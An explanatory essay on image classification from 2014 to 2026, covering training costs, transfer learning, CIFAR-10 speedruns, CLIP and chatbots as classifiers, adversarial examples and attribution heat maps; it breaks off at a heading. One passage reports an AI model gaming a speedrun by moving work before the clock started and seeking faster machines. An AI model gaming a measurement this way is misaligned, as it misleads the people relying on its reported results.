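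No one should expect 100 per cent on this measure, because some reference labels are wrong and others name only one of several objects in the picture. For this reason, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) proposed a score that accepts any plausible label. When a classifier scores 89 per cent, some of its remaining errors are real mistakes and others are cases where the correct label is disputed.

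## 2014 to 2026: the cost falls until a laptop is enough

In *Tasks*, an xkcd webcomic from September 2014, a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user took a photo in a national park. She says she needs a few hours. He then asks for the app to check whether the photo is of a bird, and she says, "I'll need a research team and five years." A hidden caption on xkcd's website retells the story of MIT's Summer Vision Project. In its version, Marvin Minsky is in charge and a couple of undergraduates do the work.

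The photo website Flickr put up a working version within weeks. It used the location stored with the photo to check for the park and a convolutional network to check for the bird. Flickr's engineers had been developing the network for about a year, and it could already recognise more than 1,000 things. Flickr joked that this had taken "less than 5 years to build", according to explain xkcd's *1425*, a fan page about the strip.

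*Is it a bird?*, a lesson from the free online course fast.ai, starts from the same comic and has beginners build the half that recognises birds. A short program downloads a few hundred pictures each of birds and forests, sets aside a fifth of them for testing, and adjusts an 18-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet. The adjustment takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and usually under ten seconds on a GPU, and the resulting model generally labels every test picture correctly. But the test is easy because the two sets of pictures also differ in colour and background.

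### What a laptop can and can't do

A laptop might run a classifier that someone else has trained, adapt it to new classes, or train one from scratch. These tasks take very different amounts of computation, but people often don't distinguish between them when they say that image classification has become cheap.

Take ResNet-50, the 50-layer residual network. Labelling one image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 4 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 8 billion operations. Training costs about three times as much per image, because the program also has to calculate slopes for every layer's weights and inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use this rule to estimate the cost of whole training runs. For 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images it gives

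8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 90 × 1.28 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The following table assumes a computer that carries out 10¹² operations per second.

| Job | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Label one image | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.008 seconds |
| Train a new last layer on 1,000 photos, keeping the other layers fixed | 8 × 10¹² | 8 seconds |
| Adjust every layer in three passes over 1,000 photos | 7 × 10¹³ | 72 seconds |
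| Train on ImageNet from random weights | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 32 days |

The rate is a round figure for a good laptop. It corresponds to a chip that peaks at about 3.3 × 10¹² operations per second and uses 30 per cent of that capacity for useful work, the share Erdil and Besiroglu often assume when they lack better data. The table leaves out the time needed to read and resize the pictures, and its figures hold only if the machine doesn't overheat or run out of memory. Even a laptop ten times slower could label 12 images a second, but it would need most of a year to train the network.

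The AlexNet team's two gaming cards together averaged about 10¹² operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and it took five to six days.

A laptop is enough to use or adapt a classifier, but people who want to train one quickly on all of ImageNet rent faster machines. The cost of doing so also fell quickly. DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, set a target of 93 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and its organisers' own first run cost $2,323. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) reports a three-hour run that cost $25, and another entry lowered the cost to $12.60.

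### Reusing layers and shrinking them

The bird lesson needs little computing because somebody else has already done most of the training. In ResNet-50, everything before the last layer turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. To tell bobcats from cougars, one can replace the 1,000 ImageNet sums with two new ones and train only their weights. That means setting about 4,000 weights instead of 25 million, so a few hundred photographs may be enough. This method, called transfer learning, works because numbers that can separate 1,000 classes of object are usually good at separating others. Flickr's network had the same structure, with one set of shared layers feeding more than 1,000 small yes-or-no classifiers, including one for birds.

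The programmer Simon Willison built exactly this bobcat and cougar classifier after one fast.ai lesson. He had believed deep learning always needed a huge amount of data, and he says the biggest thing he learned from the course was the power of transfer learning (Willison, 2019).

*Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how accurate networks ran well on GPUs in data centres, while devices outside them, such as phones, had too little computing capacity and power. Google's MobileNet, from 2017, reduced the computation by splitting each convolution into two steps. An ordinary layer of 3 × 3 filters with 256 input maps and 256 output maps needs 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiplications at each position. MobileNet first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each input map separately, which takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications, and then mixes the maps with 1 × 1 filters, which takes 256 × 256 =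 65,536. The total is 67,840, almost nine times fewer. In exchange, the layer can no longer give each pair of input and output maps its own spatial pattern, though this turned out to matter little for many purposes.

### How much came from better methods

Chips also became faster over these years, so falling prices alone don't show how much the methods improved. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train AlexNet and a series of later networks on ImageNet until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, 79.1 per cent in their version. By 2019 the number of operations had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Using the original Moore's law, they estimated that hardware improved by a factor of 11 over the same period, a gain that multiplies the one from better methods.

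A network can save operations by needing fewer passes over the images or by making each pass cheaper.

| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| InceptionV1 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Each pass through the training data took more computation for InceptionV1 than for AlexNet, but InceptionV1 needed so few passes that it used less computation in total. EfficientNet, whose design came partly from an automated search, reached AlexNet's accuracy in four passes. The computation needed to run a finished network fell at a similar pace. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with one-eighteenth of the operations per image.

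The factor of 44 is a rough estimate. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the later networks' step size during training, which often increased the measured saving in compute by a factor of two to four. But they didn't tune any of the later networks specifically to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so the true saving could be larger.

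Erdil and Besiroglu object to the choice of a single target. An easy target makes better methods look less important, since an old network could have reached it with a bit more computing. A hard target makes them look all-important, because an old network might never reach it. They instead fitted one formula to the published results of many ImageNet networks:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. C is effective computing and D is effective data, and both can grow through better methods as well as through more computing or data. In the fitted formula, each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the number of operations adds about 0.107. A year of better methods therefore raises C as much as about one and a half doublings, or one doubling every eight months. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave a final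 estimate of nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25 months.

The differences within that interval compound. Over seven years, halving every 25 months cuts the computing needed by a factor of 10, halving every nine months by about 650, and halving every four months by 2 million. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within the interval. According to the formula, better methods account for about 65 per cent of the improvement in accuracy between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and more computing accounts for the rest. From ResNet-50 to the largest vision transformer in the analysis, the share from better methods falls to 34 per cent.

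### Training in under two seconds

Even training from scratch has become quick for a small enough problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. Programmers compete to reach 94 per cent accuracy on its test images, roughly a human score, in the shortest time on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, lists how much time each improvement saved. An ordinary convolutional network with well-chosen settings needed 45 passes through the training images, which took 18.3 seconds. Calculating the first layer's filters in advance, instead of training them, saved the most time and cut the total to 8.0 seconds. Jordan used the statistics of 2 × 2 patches in the training images to choose filters whose outputs were uncorrelated and varied equally. Initializing the later layers so that their outputs nearly copied their inputs saved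 another 1.2 seconds.

Jordan also made a smaller improvement to how pictures are mirrored during training. Programs usually decide at random on each pass whether to flip a picture, so about half the pictures appear the same way round twice in a row. Jordan flipped each picture on every other pass, so any two consecutive passes include both versions. The final recipe needs 9.9 passes and 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take the laptop in the table above about six minutes. In 2011 the best method reached only 80.5 per cent accuracy with 26 times as many operations, so faster chips cannot explain the gain in accuracy.

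Jordan later lowered the time to 2.59 seconds in *cifar10-airbench*, and the company Hiverge lowered it to 1.98. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 set the latest record, 1.828 seconds. According to Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable trained the classifier first on pictures shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and finally at full size. It also moved some of the work to before the clock started and looked for faster machines. Fulcrum removed those tricks and ran the recipe 200 times to get the 1.828 seconds.

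Times this short don't require a data centre. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) reports 3.68 seconds for a recipe of this kind on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card. Higher accuracy takes longer. In Jordan's list, the record for 96 per cent on an A100 was 27.3 seconds, compared with seven minutes for the training that most CIFAR-10 studies use. The AI agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) shortened their own run of the recipe from 26.4 seconds to 25.1.

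### Labels from written descriptions

All the classifiers so far need labelled examples of every class, but CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, needs only the class names. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, which output lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. In each batch, gradient descent made each image's list more similar to the list for its own text and less similar to the lists for the other texts.

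To classify a photograph, the user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and can add a class by writing another description. CLIP scores how closely the direction of the photograph's list matches that of each description's list, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then multiplies the scores by about 100 and uses the results as logits. If husky, wolf and fox score 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, their logits are about 27, 25 and 20, and softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001.

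The largest version of CLIP reached about 76 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification. It still relied on human supervision, in the form of hundreds of millions of captions, and the method does poorly with fewer. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) reports 50.0 per cent for CLIP trained on 30 million images, whereas the leading models of this type use 5 to 10 billion.

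### Asking a chatbot

Since about 2023 people have also been able to ask a general multimodal model, which accepts pictures and text and answers in text, what is in a photograph. For a while this was less accurate than earlier methods. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites 60.6 per cent on ImageNet for OpenAI's GPT-4V, even with all 1,000 options in the prompt, and 74.8 per cent for a version of CLIP.

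*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 77.2 per cent for the newer GPT-4o, 74.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 62.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An open model of the CLIP type scored 84.4, and the best specialist 90.9. The researchers grouped several pictures into each request to save money. At least one model, o4-mini, did better with smaller groups, so its score of 55.9 per cent is probably too low.

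*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy depends heavily on how it is asked for a label. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6 per cent when it had to pick the reference label from four options and the three wrong ones were random. It scored 90.7 per cent when the wrong options were ones that a good classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 per cent when it was given the full list of 1,000 classes. Models also give answers that are not on the list. Counting a synonym as an error is harsh, so Kisel and colleagues used a text network to match each answer outside the list to the class name closest in meaning. This added one point to GPT-4o's score and more than nine to that of LLaVA-OneVision, which had given answers outside the list for 27 per cent of images.

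They also had people relabel the images of 625 classes, leaving out most of the animals that only experts can tell apart. The annotators found objects from more than one class in 38 per cent of the images.

| Model | Training | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Includes ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Images with captions, like CLIP | 84.1% | 87.1% |
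| GPT-4o | General multimodal model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | General multimodal model | 68.7% | 76.7% |

The new scoring accepts any correct label and counts every answer as right for the 4 per cent of images that fit no class. This leniency helps all the models, but GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 still shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Where the annotators chose a single label that differed from the original, GPT-4o agreed with them on 38 per cent of images and EVA-02 on only 27 per cent. Part of EVA-02's lead evidently came from learning how ImageNet was labelled, including the mistakes.

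OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, so these scores are little guide to the best models of late 2026. A somewhat newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, still had trouble with details of birds in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026). It correctly named the colours of the birds' parts 61 per cent of the time and the shapes of those parts 47 per cent of the time.

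With a general model, the user doesn't have to train anything, but each label takes far more computing. Qwen3-VL uses 22 billion weights for every token (a short piece of text or image). At two operations per weight, that is 44 billion operations per token, over five times what ResNet-50 needs for a whole photograph. A prompt that lists 1,000 class names is at least 1,000 tokens long, so one label takes more than 5,000 times as many operations as ResNet-50 needs, unless the program saves its work on the list between pictures. ResNet-50 is therefore still the sensible choice for sorting a million holiday photographs.

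Nobody had to know how a network produces its labels to reduce these costs. Jordan kept a change if the network reached 94 per cent accuracy sooner, and the fast.ai student reuses millions of weights without examining them. When Flickr's engineers explained their bird detector in 2014, they wrote that its middle layers "might recognize higher-level concepts, like eyes and beaks", but they didn't need to know whether this was true for the website to work.

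## From 2013: tiny changes to an image that change its label

In 2013, researchers from Google, Facebook and two universities took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) called such images adversarial examples. The guess that Flickr's engineers made a year later about eyes and beaks cannot explain this behaviour.

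They found the changes by turning training around. The weights stay fixed and a search adjusts the pixels instead, looking for the smallest change r that gives the image x a chosen wrong label. It minimises

c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, wrong label)

where c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. Over 64 photographs the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The search succeeded for every image the group tried, on every network.

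Random changes cause far fewer errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 51 per cent of the digits were still labelled correctly under random noise so strong that people could hardly read them. Tailored changes about a sixteenth as large caused every digit to be mislabelled.

Changes designed to fool one network often fooled others too. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on one half of MNIST's training images and a third network on the other half, then designed changes to fool the first. These changes made the second network mislabel 26 per cent of the images and the third 6 per cent. When the researchers enlarged the changes by a little over half, the figures rose to 98 and 43 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for random noise of the same size.

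A network can give different labels to two pictures that people cannot tell apart. Test images could not have revealed this, because a camera practically never produces a picture with these particular changes. Before this was discovered, it seemed natural to assume that a network with a near-human score detects roughly what people see, and would therefore give both pictures the same label.

### Confident labels for meaningless patterns

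Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, challenged the same assumption with pictures that people could not recognise. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, their program kept the picture that had received the highest probability from AlexNet. It made random mutations and replaced a picture whenever a mutated one got a higher probability. When the program drew the pictures using formulas that favour symmetry and repetition, the median probability reached 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, similar to that for real photographs, and many pictures exceeded 99.99 per cent. When it mutated each pixel separately, the median was 22 per cent after 20,000 rounds, but pictures that looked like television static still reached 99 per cent for 45 classes.

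Many of these fooling images share visible features with the objects AlexNet labels them as. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the probability slightly, as one would expect if AlexNet adds up evidence from parts whether or not they form a whole object. Softmax also makes the probabilities look more impressive than they are. The labels don't include "none of these", so 99.99 per cent only means that one logit is far above the rest.

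Nguyen and colleagues tried to make an MNIST network resist fooling images by adding a class for them and retraining. They did this over many rounds, and each time an evolutionary algorithm produced new images that fooled the retrained network.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples are very rare but lie close to almost every normal image. Other researchers blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that adversarial examples arise because the networks are too linear.

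Take a classifier that computes a logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose that no value may change by more than ε. To raise the logit as far as possible, add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the logit rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With four weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 and an ε of 0.01, the rise is a negligible 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by one brightness step, 1/255, raises the logit by 5.9. In the earlier example with logits of 4 for husky, 2 for wolf and 1 for fox, that would raise the wolf logit to 7.9 and the probability of "wolf" from 0.11 to 0.98, if the other two logits stayed the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If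 all the weights are about equally large, random changes typically move the logit by only 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to logits, but the chain rule gives the slope of the loss for every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues used these slopes in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every value moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. This takes one step instead of a long search. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change InceptionV1's label for a photograph. That is roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store after the network's scaling. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error to 99.9 per cent and a deeper network's to 89.4 per cent. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

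The argument also explains why an image altered to fool one network can also fool another. The effect depends on the direction of the change, not the exact point it reaches, and networks trained for the same task probably learn similar weights. When the deeper network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time.

Deep networks are only approximately linear. A network with ReLU is exactly linear while no neuron switches between zero and a positive response. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its altered version and found more non-linearity there than in random directions. The one-step attack still works, so the slopes at the starting image are a good guide to a harmful direction, but they don't fully describe how the network's output changes along the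 line. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

### Patterns that people don't see

The patterns might be useful for predicting the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any number computed from an image a feature. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so a network should learn both kinds.

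Their main experiment began with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly until this network assigned it to another class, then replaced the correct label with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled: a cat is labelled "deer", for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

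| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a randomly chosen class and labelled with it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class for each original class and labelled with it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because its network never saw a cat labelled "cat". If every cat in training was labelled "deer", a network that relied on visible shape would label normal cats "deer" and score close to zero. Only the alterations connected the pictures to their new labels in a way that could help on the test, so they must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs of deer and help to identify the animal.

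In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly what an attack-resistant network responds to. A network trained on those images in the ordinary way was also considerably resistant to attack, so the training data must be part of the reason networks are vulnerable.

### The discussion in Distill

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first and that each reproduced the main result. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the result was a special case of networks relying on superficial correlations, and wanted researchers to study more than tiny pixel changes.

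Pushing an image towards "deer" might add a faint trace of the patterns that people see in deer, and the new network might learn from it. Goh (2019) checked this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5 per cent on normal images after training on the random-class collection, so such traces explain part of the 63.3 per cent. After training on the fixed-class collection, it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7 per cent evidently has another source.

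Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations were not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, let it label CIFAR-10's training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, along with the labels it gave them. A new network trained on these unaltered images labeled 49.7 per cent of the normal test images correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the second partly recovers. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is a special case of copying one network into another.

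Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful for labelling normal images. Each step of the attack moved the image in a direction that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random weights, still labelled it correctly. The attack fooled its target network 98.6 per cent of the time, but it made a newly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for the standard attack. A network trained on these images with their wrong labels learned to match the visible shapes to those labels, and it labelled only 2.5 per cent of normal images correctly.

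Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that some do, and that repairing a network's quirks will not remove those. They accepted Wallace's idea of copying, but argued that copying helps a new network only if the copied features are useful on normal images. Nakkiran's examples support this, because those images also had labels from an existing network, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

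The reply makes a convincing case that people overlook useful patterns, but a weaker one about how much networks prefer them. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-class experiment with the standard attack and larger changes, the new network scored 23.7 or 33.2 per cent on normal images, depending on how the attack measured the size of a change. The network that scored 23.7 per cent followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns. The discussion in *Distill* distinguished two kinds of adversarial example, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats them separately.

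### Overlapping features as a cause

A more recent proposal is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network holds more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. In normal images few features are active at once, so these errors stay small. But if the direction for snow overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 other features, an attacker who raises each of those features by 0.2 raises the reading for snow by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, without adding any snow. This is the same sum as in the linearity argument, with features in place of pixels.

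In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased the overlap, and attacks generally did more damage. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. But overlap did not fully account for vulnerability, which dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the resistant networks were often harder to attack than their overlap predicted.

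Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of an 18-layer ResNet trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. With the same number of features, the autoencoders reproduced the activity of the more resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features than normal ones, 351 compared with 126 in the last stage. Both measures are indirect. Training a network to resist attacks changes many things about it, and its activity may become easier to reproduce for some other reason.

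Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could control how much features overlapped in parts of their networks. In a toy network with as many hidden neurons as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. Overlap could also explain why attacks made for one network often work on another. When the training data forced separate toy networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98 per cent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 per cent when the arrangements were free to vary.

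Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the logits. When that layer had only two numbers to represent ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted much of an attack's side effects on the other logits (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The narrow version also classified poorly, with 59 per cent accuracy against 89. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, which is a weaker claim than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that it may be the main cause.

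### Training against attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which puts one optimisation inside another:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over permitted changes δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the change that most increases the current network's error. It usually repeats the one-step attack with a smaller step and, after each step, pulls back any pixel value that has moved by more than ε. The outer part uses ordinary gradient descent to train the network on the altered image with its correct label. As the weights change, old attacks stop working, so the program has to search again for every batch. With three inner steps, training takes about four times as much computing as usual.

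Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler version, training on a mix of normal digits and digits altered by one-step attacks. This cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on normal ones. Training with random noise barely helped.

Resistant networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on normal images from harder collections. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that they are 12.2 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap is 29.5 points. The last two explanations both predict this loss. If some useful patterns are easy to alter, a network that ignores them has less evidence to use, and if resistance requires less overlap between features, the network has room for fewer of them.

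Researchers measure resistance as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. *RobustBench*, a public ranking, measures it with a set of attacks called AutoAttack. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255. At that size, the standard attack in Nakkiran's test fooled an ordinary network 99.6 per cent of the time. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the ranking. The leading entry from 2023 in that copy had a robust accuracy of 71.1 per cent and labelled 93.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. It had trained on 50 million additional synthetic images.

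In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the robust accuracy to about 74 per cent, and Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised it to about 75. Bartoldson's group also showed people some of the images that had fooled its network. The group estimated that people would label about 90 per cent of attacked images correctly, because some changes made the tiny pictures ambiguous. The remaining gap to people is therefore about 15 points. On ImageNet, where the usual ε is 4/255, Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported about 71 per cent in 2024 for a very large vision transformer trained on around a billion images from the web.

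*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes from a study of 21 ImageNet classifiers that a network can resist tiny changes to images and still not categorize them as people do.

A dog's pointed ears and pale muzzle are not enough to explain the label "husky", because both are still there after an attack has changed the label to "ostrich". A better explanation has to cover what else counted towards "husky", why a chosen change alters the label when random noise of the same size doesn't, and why the same change often fools a network trained on other photographs. Ilyas and colleagues doubt that such an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people for ordinary networks, because some of the evidence those networks use consists of patterns that people don't perceive. Nakkiran's examples need a further explanation based on one network's own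 weights, because they fool only that network.

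## From 2013: heat maps of the pixels that matter, and how they were tested

In 2013, two groups began to map which pixels a classifier's label depends on. These heat maps became the most common way to explain a label. At first people judged them mainly by whether they looked right, but some of the maps that looked most convincing failed when researchers devised stricter tests.

### Covering parts of the picture

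In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position, a method known as occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct label most. The most active neuron is evidently not always the one the label depends on.

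Occlusion tests the network directly, but it is slow. Moving the square eight pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 image takes 28 × 28 = 784 runs of the network. Occlusion also misses evidence that occurs twice. If a picture shows two huskies, covering only one may change nothing.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides several regions at once. It divides the picture into patches of similar colour, hides random sets of them, and records the label's probability each time. Then it fits a simple formula to the results:

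probability ≈ b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and wᵢ is the patch's score. If a patch of snow has a score of 0.4 for "wolf", hiding it lowers the probability of "wolf" by about 0.4. A sum like this cannot represent the effect of two patches that matter only together.

### Following the slopes

Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman used calculus instead of covering anything. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the score of each pixel value xᵢ is the slope, or gradient, of the logit z for the chosen label:

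scoreᵢ = ∂z / ∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues later built their one-step attack from very similar slopes, so a gradient map shows where tiny changes would have the most effect. That can differ from where the logit came from. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that has one input:

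f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient assigns x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

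F is the network's output for the label, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the black parts of a penguin always score zero.

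Shapley values, which economists use to divide shared costs, also satisfy completeness. The program starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages the credit over every possible order. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. The output rises only when the later of the two is switched, so each input gets all the credit in half of the orders and scores 0.5. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial possible orders, so SHAP, a popular program from 2017, approximates them by hiding groups of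 pixels.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If Aₖ(i, j) is the response of neuron k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions, then

aₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂z / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )

The first line estimates how strongly each neuron raises or lowers the logit. The second multiplies the neurons' responses at each position by these weights, adds them up, and sets negative totals to 0. Suppose a neuron that responds to fur has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to grass has a weight of −0.3. A position with responses of 2 and 1 scores 0.7, and a position with responses of 0 and 3 scores 0. For VGG, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the result of guided backpropagation, a version of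 the gradient that discards negative slopes at every ReLU on the way back. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

They also altered a picture of a cat and a dog until VGG labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. But VGG now gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, so a sensible-looking map for a label is no evidence that the network gives that label a high probability.

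### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

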